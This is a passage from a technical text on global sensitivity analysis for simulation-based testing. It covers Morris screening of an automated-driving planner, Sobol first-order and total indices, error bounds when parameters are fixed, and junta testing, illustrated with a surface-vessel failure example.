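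Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2022), in *On performing screening analysis with the Innovative Algorithm*, avoid the need for known signs by computing first-order and total indices for each group. These are shares of variance, so opposite effects within a group do not cancel in the group's total index. If D is the number of parameters, K the number of important ones and N the sample size, the cost lies between

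2N(K + log₂(D/K)) and 2ND runs

The order of the list determines where in this range the number of runs falls. For a test function with 20 inputs, ten of them important, a sample size of 10 leads to 220 runs when the important inputs stand together and 400 when they alternate with unimportant ones. Using engineering knowledge to put the likely candidates side by side can therefore save runs. Azzini and colleagues recommend a sample size of only 8 to 12 for screening, and they acknowledge that the method is a little tricky to implement. So few samples can work for effects found across much of the parameter space, but a group that matters in one scenario out of a hundred will often get an index of zero.

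### A screening of an automated driving function

Fraikin, Funk and colleagues (2019), engineers at BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested Morris screening on a real control system and checked the results with a much larger analysis. In *Dimensionality reduction and identification of valid parameter bounds for the efficient calibration*, they examined eight parameters of the software that plans an automated car's path. These are settings of the car, such as the highest sideways acceleration it may plan, and not conditions in the scenario, but the screening works the same way. The output was a comfort score between 0 and 1, which the engineers had fitted to driving studies. It depends on the car's speed and on how strongly and how often the car sways in its lane.

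They screened six manoeuvres separately with a radial design. For each manoeuvre they divided every parameter's range into ten intervals, measured the elementary effects in each interval, and cut off the outer parts of the range where the parameter had no influence. They then reused the runs within the remaining ranges to score the parameters, combining the two Morris measures as

s = √(μ*² + σ²)

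This keeps parameters whose effects have a small average but vary a lot. They then rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1, and dropped every parameter that scored below 0.01.

| Manoeuvre | Parameters at or above 0.01 | Parameters below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane on a curvy road | P1, P2, P5, P6, P7, P8 | P3, P4 |
| Changing lanes on a motorway | P2 to P8 | P1 |
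| Accelerating | P2 | All others |
| Decelerating | P2 | All others |
| Overtaking a slower vehicle | P2 | All others |
| Changing lanes and stopping | P1, P2 | All others |

The parameters that matter depend on the manoeuvre. P3 and P4 scored zero in lane keeping, but 0.874 and 1 in the motorway lane change, where P4 was the most influential parameter. A team that screened only lane keeping and applied the result to every manoeuvre would have dropped P4. No parameter fell below the cutoff in all six manoeuvres, so the screening justifies a shorter list for each manoeuvre, but a list shared by all six would need to keep all eight parameters.

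Fraikin and colleagues state that they reduced the number of parameters by 47.5 per cent on average, but their published reductions for the six manoeuvres average 54 per cent. One of these reductions also seems to be wrong. They give 25 per cent for changing lanes and stopping, although six of the eight parameters scored zero. Correcting this figure to 75 per cent raises the average to 62.5 per cent.

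The rescaling is a more serious problem. It always gives the weakest parameter a score of exactly zero, however much influence it has, so the procedure drops at least one parameter every time. In the motorway lane change, P1's score of zero could mean that it had no effect on comfort or only that it had less effect than the other seven parameters. A tester who copies this method should keep the original values of μ* and σ and compare them with a change in the output that would matter.

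The engineers checked the result with a variance-based analysis of lane keeping, which took 16,400 runs. They report that the Morris scores took about 1,000 runs, or roughly 111 starting points, far more than the usual 4 to 15. To judge whether that was enough, they recomputed the scores on 500 random resamples of the results. After about 1,000 runs, the scores of the top two parameters, P8 and P7, were clearly separated, but those of P5 and P6 still overlapped, as did those of P1 and P2. The figure of 1,000 also excludes the step that narrowed the ranges, which needed about 10,000 runs, so the complete procedure took about 40 per cent fewer runs than the variance-based analysis.

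Both methods separated the four strong parameters from the four weak ones. They disagreed about P3 and P4, which the Morris screening had scored at zero. The variance-based analysis gave each of them a first-order index of 0.047 and a total index of 0.061, so each parameter was involved in about 6 per cent of the variance in comfort. The cutoff of 0.01 would have kept both. Fraikin and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider the values small enough to justify dropping both parameters.

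Sampling error is a poor explanation for those total indices. The formula averages the squared differences between runs that differ in only one parameter. In a deterministic simulator, a parameter with no effect produces no differences, so its total index is exactly zero at any sample size. Either P3 and P4 changed the comfort score in some runs, or the simulator gave different results for identical settings. Repeating a few runs unchanged would have shown which. An error of this size may be acceptable when tuning comfort, since the engineers can still adjust the car afterwards. But in a failure search, the few runs in which a dropped parameter changes the result could be the ones in which the system fails.

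## Measuring influence with Sobol indices

The variance-based analysis that contradicted the Morris scores for the automated car used Sobol indices. A Sobol index is a share of the output's variance over all scenarios, so a cutoff of 0.01 always means one per cent of that variance, whereas a Morris score has the units of the output, such as metres of margin. Sobol indices usually take many more runs to estimate than Morris scores.

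### Splitting the variance

Suppose a vessel fails exactly when fog and heavy traffic coincide, and each occurs independently in half of all scenarios. The vessel fails in a quarter of them, so the failure indicator has a mean of 0.25. The mean rises to 0.5 in foggy scenarios and falls to 0 in the rest, so the effect of fog alone is +0.25 when fog is present and −0.25 when it is absent. Heavy traffic has the same effect. The interaction is what remains of the indicator after subtracting its overall mean and both separate effects.

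| Fog | Heavy traffic | Output | Mean | Fog alone | Traffic alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| No | No | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Each of the last three columns averages zero, and so does the product of any two of them. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of the output. Each variance is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the total is 0.1875, the variance of an indicator that equals 1 a quarter of the time (0.25 × 0.75). Fog alone, traffic alone and their interaction each explain a third of the output's variance.

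The same steps work for any number of independent parameters, provided that the output has a finite variance:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f_12…d(x1, …, xd)

Here f₀ is the overall mean. The term f_i is the mean output at a given value of x_i, minus f₀. The term f_ij is the mean output at given values of x_i and x_j, minus f₀, f_i and f_j, and the later terms follow the same pattern. Since all products of different terms average zero, the variance V of the output splits in the same way:

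V = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…d

With 12 parameters this sum has 4,095 terms, far too many to estimate one by one.

### First-order and total indices

Two summaries per parameter are usually enough. The first-order index is the share of variance that the parameter explains alone:

S_i = V_i / V = Var(E[f | x_i]) / V

The total index adds every interaction that involves the parameter. With three parameters, T_1 = S_1 + S_12 + S_13 + S_123. In general,

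T_i = E[Var(f | all parameters except x_i)] / V

Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, explain the difference between S_i and T_i in terms of what the tester knows. S_i is the average share of the variance that would disappear if the tester learned the value of x_i. T_i is the average share that would remain if the tester knew the value of every parameter except x_i. In the fog example, S is 1/3 and T is 2/3 for both parameters.

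Only the total index is relevant to deciding whether to drop a parameter. Suppose that another vessel drifts into danger only when wind and current push it the same way, and that each independently pushes to port or starboard with equal probability. The vessel fails half the time whatever the wind direction, so the first-order index of wind is zero, and so is that of current. But reversing either one always changes the outcome, so both total indices are 1. A tester who dropped parameters with a low first-order index would drop both, although together they determine the outcome. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) states that a total index is zero if and only if the output does not depend on the parameter. Strictly, the output may still depend on the parameter in cases whose combined probability is zero.

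### Exact indices for the surface vessel

In the earlier example with 12 parameters, the failure regions A and B do not overlap, so the vessel fails with probability 0.05 + 0.002 = 0.052. The variance of the failure indicator is 0.052 × 0.948 = 0.0493. The total index of sun bearing (x9) follows in four steps:

1. Hold the other 11 parameters still. Changing x9 can then alter the outcome only in the 0.02 of scenarios where closing speed (x1) and crossing angle (x3) both lie in their ranges for region B.
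2. In those scenarios the vessel fails over one tenth of the range of x9, so the variance that x9 causes is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In all others it is zero.
3. The average over all scenarios is 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.0018.
4. Dividing by the total variance gives 0.0018 / 0.0493 = 0.037.

For the first-order index, the other parameters vary freely. The probability of failure is 0.07 when x9 is between 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.05 otherwise. The variance of this probability is 0.02² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.000036, which is only 0.0007 of the total variance.

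| Parameter | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed (x1) | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Visibility (x2) | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Crossing angle (x3) | 0.0007 | 0.037 |
| Sun bearing (x9) | 0.0007 | 0.037 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.35, so interactions account for 65 per cent of the variance. The total indices add up to 1.67, which is more than 1 because an interaction between two parameters counts towards both. The total index for sun bearing is about 50 times its first-order index, but it is still small. A tester with a cutoff of 0.01 would keep sun bearing, and one with a cutoff of 0.05 would drop both x9 and x3.

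### Estimating the indices

A real simulator has no formula from which to calculate the indices, so the tester estimates them from runs:

1. Draw two independent tables of random scenarios, A and B, with N rows each and one column per parameter.
2. For each parameter, copy table A and replace that parameter's column with the same column from B.
3. Simulate every row of A and of the copies.
4. Compare each row of A with the same row of each copy. The two scenarios differ in only one parameter.

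Here is one row for the vessel, showing the four parameters that matter:

| Scenario | x1 | x2 | x3 | x9 | Failure indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of A | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Same row of B | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A with x2 from B | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A with x9 from B | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1 |

Changing x9 turns a success into a failure, and changing x2 does nothing. Jansen's estimator averages the squares of such differences:

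T_i ≈ (1 / 2NV) Σ [f(row of A) − f(same row with x_i from B)]²

The tester estimates V from the runs of table A. The formula has a factor of one half because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. Jansen published the formula in 1999, but Saltelli and colleagues say it first appeared in a Russian-language paper from 1982.

Simulating A and its d copies takes N(d + 1) runs. Simulating table B takes another N runs, which brings the total to N(d + 2) and also gives the first-order indices. With N = 1,000, analyzing the vessel's 12 parameters takes 14,000 runs.

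Small first-order indices are hard to estimate. The usual method pairs runs that share the value of x_i and differ in everything else, averages the products of their outputs, and subtracts the square of the mean output. If the mean is large and the index small, these two numbers are almost equal. Owen (2012), in *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices*, discusses a test function with a mean of 27, so the squared mean is 729, while the weakest input explains a variance of only 0.0675. An earlier experiment with 256,000 samples overestimated that variance by a factor of 2.2. *A Bayesian approach for global sensitivity analysis of (multi-fidelity) computer codes* (2013) also describes inaccuracy at small values as the main weakness of two common estimators.

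Owen's remedy subtracts a different random run from each of the two outputs before multiplying them. If x_i hardly matters, both differences are small, and so is their product. In one test, this was over 4,000 times as efficient for the weakest input as a common estimator that subtracts a random run from only one output. It does worse on large indices, and in another test it was about a quarter less efficient than the common estimator for inputs that explained 16.5 per cent of the variance.

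Jansen's estimator for the total index avoids the subtraction, which helps a tester decide what to drop, but its estimates vary a lot from one sample to the next when failures are rare. With the failure indicator, every squared difference is 0 or 1, and for x9 it is 1 in only 0.36% of pairs. A sample of 1,000 rows therefore contains fewer than four informative pairs on average.

*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) notes that estimates from such paired runs often converge too slowly to be practical when failures are rare. First-order indices can instead be estimated from the failing runs of a specialised rare-event search. Estimating total indices this way requires estimating a probability density in d − 1 dimensions, which is practical only with few parameters. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) reports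 stable total indices from 600,000 points for a system with four inputs and a failure probability of about 0.014, but some of the small first-order indices still had large relative errors.

### Indices for groups of parameters

A tester usually wants to drop several parameters at once. The total index of a group is the share of variance that involves at least one of its members. The tester estimates it by swapping all of the group's columns together, which takes N more runs. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) recommends group indices where many variables represent one physical quantity, such as a material whose strength varies from place to place. The hundreds of random waves in a simulated sea surface are a similar case.

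The index of a group is generally not the sum of its members' indices. Crossing angle (x3) and sun bearing (x9) have total indices of 0.037 each, which sum to 0.073 before rounding. Together they can change the outcome when closing speed is between 0.3 and 0.5, which has probability 0.2. In those scenarios the vessel fails with probability 0.01, so the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The group's total index is therefore 0.2 × 0.0099 / 0.0493 = 0.040, which is barely more than either member's index and less than the sum, because the sum counts their shared interactions twice.

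When parameters are independent, a group's index is at least as large as that of any member and at most the sum of its members' indices. Hart and Gremaud (2018) note the upper limit in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*. The sum is therefore a safe substitute for the group's index if the tester can't do the extra runs. But dropping ten parameters with an index of 0.009 each could remove as much as 9 per cent of the variance, even though each index is below a cutoff of 0.01.

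The group index also equals 1 minus the share of variance that the remaining parameters explain among themselves. For the surface vessel, closing speed and visibility explain 96 per cent of the variance, so the other ten parameters together have a total index of 0.040. Dropping all ten would remove both of the other conditions for region B.

### Estimates from a surrogate

If each run takes minutes or hours, 14,000 runs may take too long. The tester can instead fit a surrogate to a few hundred runs and then compute the indices from the surrogate in almost no time. Some surrogates give the indices without any sampling. For example, if the surrogate is a weighted sum of suitable polynomials, the total index of x_i is the sum of the squared weights of all terms that contain x_i, divided by the sum of the squared weights of all terms except the constant.

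These are the exact indices of the surrogate, and they may be wrong for the simulator. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) derives limits on the error in terms of E, the surrogate's root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the simulator's output. No index can be off by more than E, and the index of a parameter that has no effect can be off by at most E². A parameter whose index is greater than E² must therefore have some effect. If E is 0.1, this threshold is 0.01.

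A low score from a surrogate is weaker evidence. A surrogate that leaves out a parameter gives it a total index of zero, but the true index can still be as high as E². Hart and Gremaud prove that a parameter's total index equals the share of variance that the best possible approximation without that parameter fails to explain. A surrogate could leave out sun bearing and still explain 96 per cent of the variance of the failure indicator.

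To rule this out, the tester would need E to be below about 0.19 and a reliable estimate of E. Panin suggests measuring E on runs not used to fit the surrogate. With 100 such runs, there is an 82 per cent chance that none lands in region B, in which case the tester would miss the error there. An output that jumps is also harder to fit, since Panin finds that the indices converge fastest when the output is smooth and has few parameters. A surrogate of the margin is therefore usually a better starting point than one of the failure indicator.

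### An upper bound from slopes

For smooth outputs, the tester can put an upper limit on the total index without estimating it directly. Let ν_i be the mean square of the output's slope in the direction of x_i, taken over the whole parameter space. If the parameters are independent and x_i is uniform between 0 and 1, then

T_i ≤ ν_i / (π² V)

Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) outline the proof in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*. Let u be the sum of all terms of the decomposition that contain x_i. For any fixed values of the other parameters, u averages zero over the range of x_i, so it can be large only if it varies with x_i. By a classical inequality, if a smooth function has mean zero between 0 and 1, the mean of its square is at most 1/π² times the mean of its squared slope. Half a cosine wave reaches this limit. Applying the inequality to u and averaging over the other parameters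 gives T_i · V ≤ ν_i / π². The right side follows because the terms without x_i have no slope in that direction, so u has the same slope along x_i as the full function.

Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, report that the bound is about 1.22 times the true index if the output is a straight line in x_i. A second version of the bound, which weights each squared slope by x_i(1 − x_i)/2, is exact in that case. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the idea to many other distributions and tested it on a function with 20 inputs. One input with a total index of 0.165 had a bound of 7.98, which is useless because no index can exceed 1. But four of the inputs with almost no influence had bounds of 0.014 or less, and these are the inputs a tester would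 want to drop.

Lamboni and colleagues used 210,000 runs to compute the slopes and 4.4 million to compute the Sobol indices for comparison, including 20 repetitions. If the tester has access to the simulator's code, adjoint differentiation can compute all the slopes at a point with at most about six times as much computation as one run, however many parameters there are.

Morris's mean absolute value μ* is closely related, since it approaches the mean absolute slope as the step shrinks. But μ* alone gives no comparable guarantee, because a few very steep places can greatly increase the mean squared slope while barely changing the mean absolute slope.

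The bound fails for an output that jumps, such as the failure indicator. The indicator is flat on both sides of a border, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and ν_i is zero for every parameter. The formula would then give closing speed a total index of zero, when the true value is 0.84. Measuring slopes with small steps doesn't solve this. With a step of 0.0001 (0.01 per cent of the range), a change in sun bearing crosses a border of region B about once in 250,000 attempts. When it does, the squared slope is 100 million, and a smaller step would make it larger.

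A margin can jump too, for example where a small change in crossing angle makes the vessel turn to port instead of starboard. The shortest distance to other traffic usually has a kink where a different ship becomes the nearest one, but kinks are harmless as long as the output stays continuous.

### How the distribution changes an index

The usual route and the ferry lane from the earlier discussion of distributions give sun bearing very different total indices, and so does a limit on visibility:

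| Scenarios | Share in which x9 can decide the outcome | Total index of x9 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route: 1% of encounters have the crossing angle for region B | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| All parameters uniform | 2% | 0.037 |
| Ferry lane: 50% of encounters have that angle | 10% | 0.16 |
| All uniform, but visibility never below 0.25 | 2% | 0.90 |

In the last row, good visibility makes region A impossible, so region B causes every failure. The sun is no more dangerous than in the second row and decides the outcome just as often, but its index is higher because the total variance has fallen from 0.0493 to 0.0020. A parameter can therefore have a low index simply because another parameter causes far more failures.

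Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, test how much the indices depend on the assumed parameter distribution, without new runs. They divide the parameter space into boxes and calculate whether giving the runs in each box more weight would raise or lower an index. They then change all the weights in the direction that moves the index most, and recompute the indices as weighted averages. To avoid relying on too few runs, they limit the change so that the relative sampling error grows by no more than half. If an index is close to zero with the original weights but not with the new ones, they advise caution in treating the parameter as unimportant.

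They tried this on the Lorenz equations, a simple model of atmospheric convection, with six uncertain parameters. One starting value had little influence under either set of weights, so they considered it safe to treat as uninfluential. The two strongest parameters stayed influential, but their indices and relative importance changed.

The method can make indices seem more robust than they are. When Hart and Gremaud replaced the uniform distribution of that starting value with one that made high values very unlikely, all the indices seemed robust. But the program had not divided the space along this parameter, so every box included some very unlikely values, which limited the change in weights to almost nothing. Hart and Gremaud corrected this by dividing the boxes along the parameter themselves. The method is also limited in a failure search, because new weights only change how much existing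 runs count. If no run shows an effect of sun bearing, its index stays at zero under any weights.

### Dependent parameters

The variance split assumes independent parameters, but wind and sea state are dependent because strong wind raises waves. Swapping columns would create scenarios such as a storm over a flat sea, which may be impossible where the vessel operates. To preserve the dependence, the tester draws each new value from its conditional distribution given the other parameters in that row.

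The indices also change their meaning. Suppose that the loss of margin is the sum of a wind effect and a wave effect, which are equally large, normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ. Using an example from Hart and Gremaud, the indices are then

S = (1 + ρ)/2 and T = (1 − ρ)/2 for each parameter

With ρ = 0.9, each parameter has a first-order index of 0.95 and a total index of 0.05. A tester who knows the wind can mostly predict the waves, so either parameter adds little once the other is known. Together they explain all of the variance, so their group index is 1. A tester who dropped both because each has a low total index would lose all of that variance.

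The rule that a group's index is at most the sum of its members' indices therefore fails for dependent parameters. In another example by Hart and Gremaud, the output is a weighted sum of five correlated inputs. The two inputs with the largest weights have total indices of 0.0087 and 0.0196, but their group index is 0.4228. Ignoring the correlations does not solve the problem, since *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) gives a three-input example where this produces wrong first-order indices.

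Before dropping several dependent parameters, the tester should estimate their total index as a group. If the tester drops only one of a pair, Hart and Gremaud suggest replacing it with its expected value given the remaining parameters, so that a scenario with strong wind still gets high waves. The search then leaves out unusual cases in which wind and waves do not match, such as a heavy swell from a distant storm on a calm day, so a vessel that fails only in such a swell would pass every run.

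## What a low total index guarantees

A tester who fixes dropped parameters at one value is running a simplified simulation, in which some scenarios will end differently than in the full one. If the parameters are independent, the total index of the dropped group limits how large this error is on average. But the limit applies to the volume of scenarios affected, so it can hold even when the simplified simulation has lost a whole failure region.

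### The fixing theorem

Let y stand for the retained parameters and z for the dropped ones, which the tester fixes at z₀. The relative error is the squared change in output, averaged over all scenarios and divided by the output's variance V:

δ(z₀) = E[(f(y, z) − f(y, z₀))²] / V

An error of 0 means that fixing z changes nothing. An error of 1 is no better than ignoring every parameter and predicting the mean output for each run. Sobol', Tarantola and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis*, relate this error to T, the total index of the dropped group:

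- δ(z₀) is at least T, whatever the fixed value.
- δ(z₀) averages exactly 2T if the tester draws z₀ at random.
- δ(z₀) is below (1 + 1/α)·T with probability at least 1 − α, for any α between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.5, for example, the error is below 3T for at least half of all fixed values. With α = 0.05, it is below 21T for at least 95% of them.

The proof starts from the variance decomposition, with its terms sorted into those that contain only retained parameters, only dropped ones, or both:

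f = f₀ + g_y(y) + g_z(z) + g_yz(y, z)

The first two terms are the same in f(y, z) and f(y, z₀), so they cancel in the difference. Four terms remain, two at z and two at z₀. The average of their squared sum has no cross terms, because the product of any two of them averages zero over y or z. The two terms at z contribute T · V, which leaves

δ(z₀) = T + (g_z(z₀)² + E[g_yz(y, z₀)²]) / V

The bracketed part cannot be negative, so the error is at least T. Averaged over random z₀, the bracketed part equals the variance of g_z plus that of g_yz, which is T · V again, so the average error is 2T. For the last statement, δ/T − 1 is never negative and has a mean of 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/α or more with probability at most α.

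Sobol' (2001) had already given the lower limit and the probability statement in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, so the exact average was new in 2007. That average is based on the same comparison of paired runs as Jansen's estimator.

Sobol' and colleagues checked the theorem on the g-function, a standard test case whose indices have exact formulas. The function is the product of eight factors of the form (|4x_i − 2| + a_i)/(1 + a_i), and a larger a_i makes x_i less influential. The fourth parameter has a total index of 0.010. They fixed it at each of 100 evenly spaced values and found a mean error of 0.020, as predicted. Fixing the five weakest parameters together, with a group index of 0.011, gave a mean error of 0.022.

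The error depends strongly on the value at which the tester fixes the parameter. For the fourth parameter, the g-function formula gives an error equal to the index at 0.25 or 0.75, and four times the index at 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean, 0.5, is therefore one of the worst values here, although Hart and Gremaud describe the mean as the common choice for independent parameters.

The theorem also works for outputs that are time series, such as the distance to the nearest ship at every second. Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith (2017), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes*, sum the squared error and the variance over the run and get the same relation between error and index. Cleaves, Alexanderian and colleagues (2019), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity analysis for models with high-dimensional inputs and functional outputs*, show that the average error is at most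 twice the index for independent inputs with other distributions and for outputs that vary in space. However, summing over time can hide a short period of danger, because an error that lasts 10 seconds of a ten-minute run counts only a sixtieth as much as one of the same size that lasts the whole run.

The proof assumes that the parameters are independent. Hart and Gremaud show that the lower limit holds without independence, and that it also applies if the tester calculates the dropped parameters from the retained ones instead of fixing them. They also derive an upper limit but call it loose. They conclude that a tight one would require assumptions about how the output behaves on sets of small probability, and a small failure region is such a set.

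### The volume of wrongly mapped scenarios

Sobol' and colleagues do not discuss failures, but their theorem has a simple meaning when the output is the failure indicator. The following derivation uses only the definition of the error. The squared difference between two indicator values is 1 if the outcomes differ and 0 if they agree. Its average is therefore the share of the parameter space in which the simplified simulation gives the wrong outcome. This wrongly mapped volume is

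W(z₀) = δ(z₀) · V

so it is at least T · V and averages 2T · V over random fixed values.

In the surface vessel example, sun bearing (x9) has a total index of 0.0365 (0.037 when rounded), and V is 0.0493. The effect of fixing x9 depends on whether it is fixed between 0.1 and 0.2, where the sun dazzles the camera.

| x9 fixed at | Failures in the simplified simulation | Wrongly mapped volume | Error δ |
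|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, or any other value outside the band | Region A only | 0.002, all missed failures | 0.041 |
| 0.15, or any other value in the band | Region A, and region B stretched across the whole range of x9 | 0.018, all false alarms | 0.365 |
| Average over random values | | 0.0036 | 0.073 |

If the dropped parameter is fixed at a value inside the band, region B stretches to a volume of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Only 0.002 of that volume is real failure, so the error is 0.018. A random value falls outside the band nine times in ten, in which case region B is missed and the error is 0.002. The average error is therefore 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.018 = 0.0036. The theorem gives the same result, since twice the total index times the variance is 2 × 0.0365 × 0.0493.

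The fixed value of x9 that hides region B has the smaller error by the theorem's measure. Closing speed and crossing angle put 2 per cent of scenarios at risk, and a map without x9 must treat all of these alike. A tenth of them fail, so calling them all safe is wrong for far fewer scenarios than calling them all failures, which is wrong for nine tenths. A tester searching for failures should prefer to call them all failures, because a few more runs can expose a false alarm, but the tester would have no sign of a missed region.

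Dropping more parameters can make a loss almost certain while barely changing the index. If the tester fixes all ten parameters other than closing speed and visibility at random values, region B remains reachable only if crossing angle and sun bearing both fall within their narrow bands. Compared with fixing x9 alone, this raises the probability of losing the region from 90 to 99 per cent, but raises the total index only from 0.037 to 0.040.

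According to *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, fixing variables with a total index near zero does not affect the predicted failure probability. That is reasonable advice for an engineer who only needs the probability. Fixing x9 at 0.5 changes the probability from 0.052 to 0.050, an error of about 4 per cent, but it also removes one of the vessel's two failure regions.

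The tester can avoid this by drawing x9 at random in each run instead of fixing it, so runs can still land in region B. But two runs with the same retained values can then end differently, which makes the border harder to map.

### How low the index must be

The theorem limits the total wrongly mapped volume, but not the number of regions in it. A volume of 0.002 could be one lost region the size of B, or 20 separate regions of 0.0001 each with unrelated causes.

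To rule out the loss of any region of volume v, the tester needs the wrongly mapped volume to stay below v. For this to hold with probability at least 1 − α over a random fixed value, the theorem requires

T ≤ v / [(1 + 1/α) · V]

For the vessel, with v = 0.002 and 95 per cent confidence, this is 0.002 / (21 × 0.0493), or about 0.0019. Common cutoffs are much higher. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) uses 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, which it describes as conservative to liberal conventions for calling a parameter uninfluential.

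| Total index of the dropped group | Average wrongly mapped volume | Limit that holds with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0019 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.052 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.104 |

At the conservative cutoff of 0.01, the limit is large enough to allow the loss of five regions the size of B. At 0.05, it is about as large as the vessel's entire failure volume, so the theorem no longer rules out losing nearly all the failures.

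These are worst-case limits, and dropping most groups with an index of 0.01 will do less damage. Still, the requirement of 0.0019 is not overcautious. Suppose region B is replaced by one of the same volume that covers all but the top 5 per cent of a dropped parameter's range. The retained parameters then put 0.002 / 0.95 = 0.0021 of scenarios at risk, and the dropped parameter's total index is 0.0021 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0493 ≈ 0.0020. Fixing that parameter at a random value loses this region with a probability of exactly 5 per cent.

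The required cutoff depends on V, so no single value suits every system. In the earlier case where visibility is always good and V is only 0.0020, an index below 0.048 is enough to protect a region of volume 0.002. The more failures a system has from other causes, the lower the cutoff must be.

The 95 per cent also applies only if the tester draws the fixed value at random. Testers often choose a default or typical value instead, such as a calm sea with the sun behind the camera. Engineers usually design the system to work in typical conditions, so these values may be more likely than random ones to hide a failure.

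A low index for the margin protects failure regions even less directly. Suppose the margin has a standard deviation of 100 metres and the dropped group has a total index of 0.01. The mean squared error then averages 0.02 × 100² = 200 square metres, a typical error of only 14 metres. But if a run with a margin of −50 metres becomes a success in the simplified simulation, its squared error is at least 2,500 square metres. With an average of 200, such runs could occupy up to 200 / 2,500 = 8 per cent of the parameter space, which is 40 times the volume of region B.

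### Testing for functions of few variables

Computer scientists have studied the similar problem of telling whether a function of many variables depends on only a few of them. They call a function a k-junta if it depends on at most k of its n variables. The vessel's failure indicator is a 4-junta with 12 variables.

A junta tester is an algorithm that evaluates a function at selected points. Each evaluation is called a query and corresponds to one simulation run. The tester must accept any k-junta and reject any function that is ε-far from every k-junta, each with probability at least 2/3. A function is ε-far from every k-junta if it differs from each one on at least a fraction ε of the inputs. The tester may give either answer for a function that is not a k-junta but is closer than ε to one.

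Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, gives an algorithm for functions whose variables and outputs take finitely many values:

1. Divide the variables at random into many small groups, and put all the groups in a pool.
2. Evaluate the function at a random point, redraw all the variables in the pool, and evaluate it again.
3. If the output changed, use repeated halving to find one group that can change it, and remove that group from the pool.
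4. Repeat for 12(k + 1)/ε rounds. Reject the function if more than k groups leave the pool, and otherwise accept it.

The number of queries is on the order of k/ε + k log k. Earlier algorithms needed roughly k²/ε queries, then roughly k^1.5/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) cites a later proof that every such algorithm needs at least on the order of k log k queries. *Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) shows that on the order of 1/ε queries are enough when ε is small enough for the given k, which matches a known lower bound.

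None of these counts depends on n, so a simulator with 1,000 parameters would need no more queries than one with 12. In *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals*, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) also obtain query counts that don't depend on n when inputs and outputs are continuous.

This efficiency is possible because acceptance guarantees little. For a failure indicator, the chance that redrawing a group changes the outcome is 2T · V, which is also the average wrongly mapped volume. Blais's algorithm therefore relies on the same evidence as a total index and has the same difficulty with small regions.

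Suppose a tester uses the algorithm to check whether the vessel's outcome depends on only two parameters, with ε = 0.01. A function that indicates failure only in region A depends on just closing speed and visibility, and it differs from the true indicator on a volume of 0.002. The true indicator is therefore within ε of a 2-junta, so the algorithm may accept it. In this case it would probably reject, because redrawing the other ten parameters changes the outcome in 0.4 per cent of its 3,600 rounds. But if region B were a hundredth of the size, because crossing angle and sun bearing each had to lie in a band a tenth as wide, the algorithm would accept about 87 per cent of the time and still meet its guarantee.

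A rejection is much stronger evidence. For each group it removes from the pool, the algorithm has found two points that differ only in that group and give different outputs. A rejection therefore means that more than k groups contain a variable that matters, so the algorithm never rejects a true k-junta.

Chen and colleagues point out that closeness means even less when failures are rare. If a system fails in less than a share ε of scenarios, its failure indicator is within ε of the zero function, which depends on no parameters. They therefore divide the disagreement by the failing volume. Under this measure, testing for k-juntas still takes only about k/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithm also needs a supply of random failing inputs, which someone searching for unknown failures does not have. Even with such a supply, an algorithm that tolerates a 5 per cent relative error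 could miss region B, which makes up only 3.8 per cent of the vessel's failure volume.

Arora and colleagues construct an extreme case by taking a function of few variables and changing its value inside a tiny ball at a random location. If the new values are large enough, the average difference in output between the changed function and any function of few variables can be as large as they like. If the ball is small enough, no fixed number of queries can reliably detect the change. They exclude such cases by assuming a limit on how large the output can be. A tester has no comparable assumption for ruling out small failure regions.

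### When the index is exactly zero

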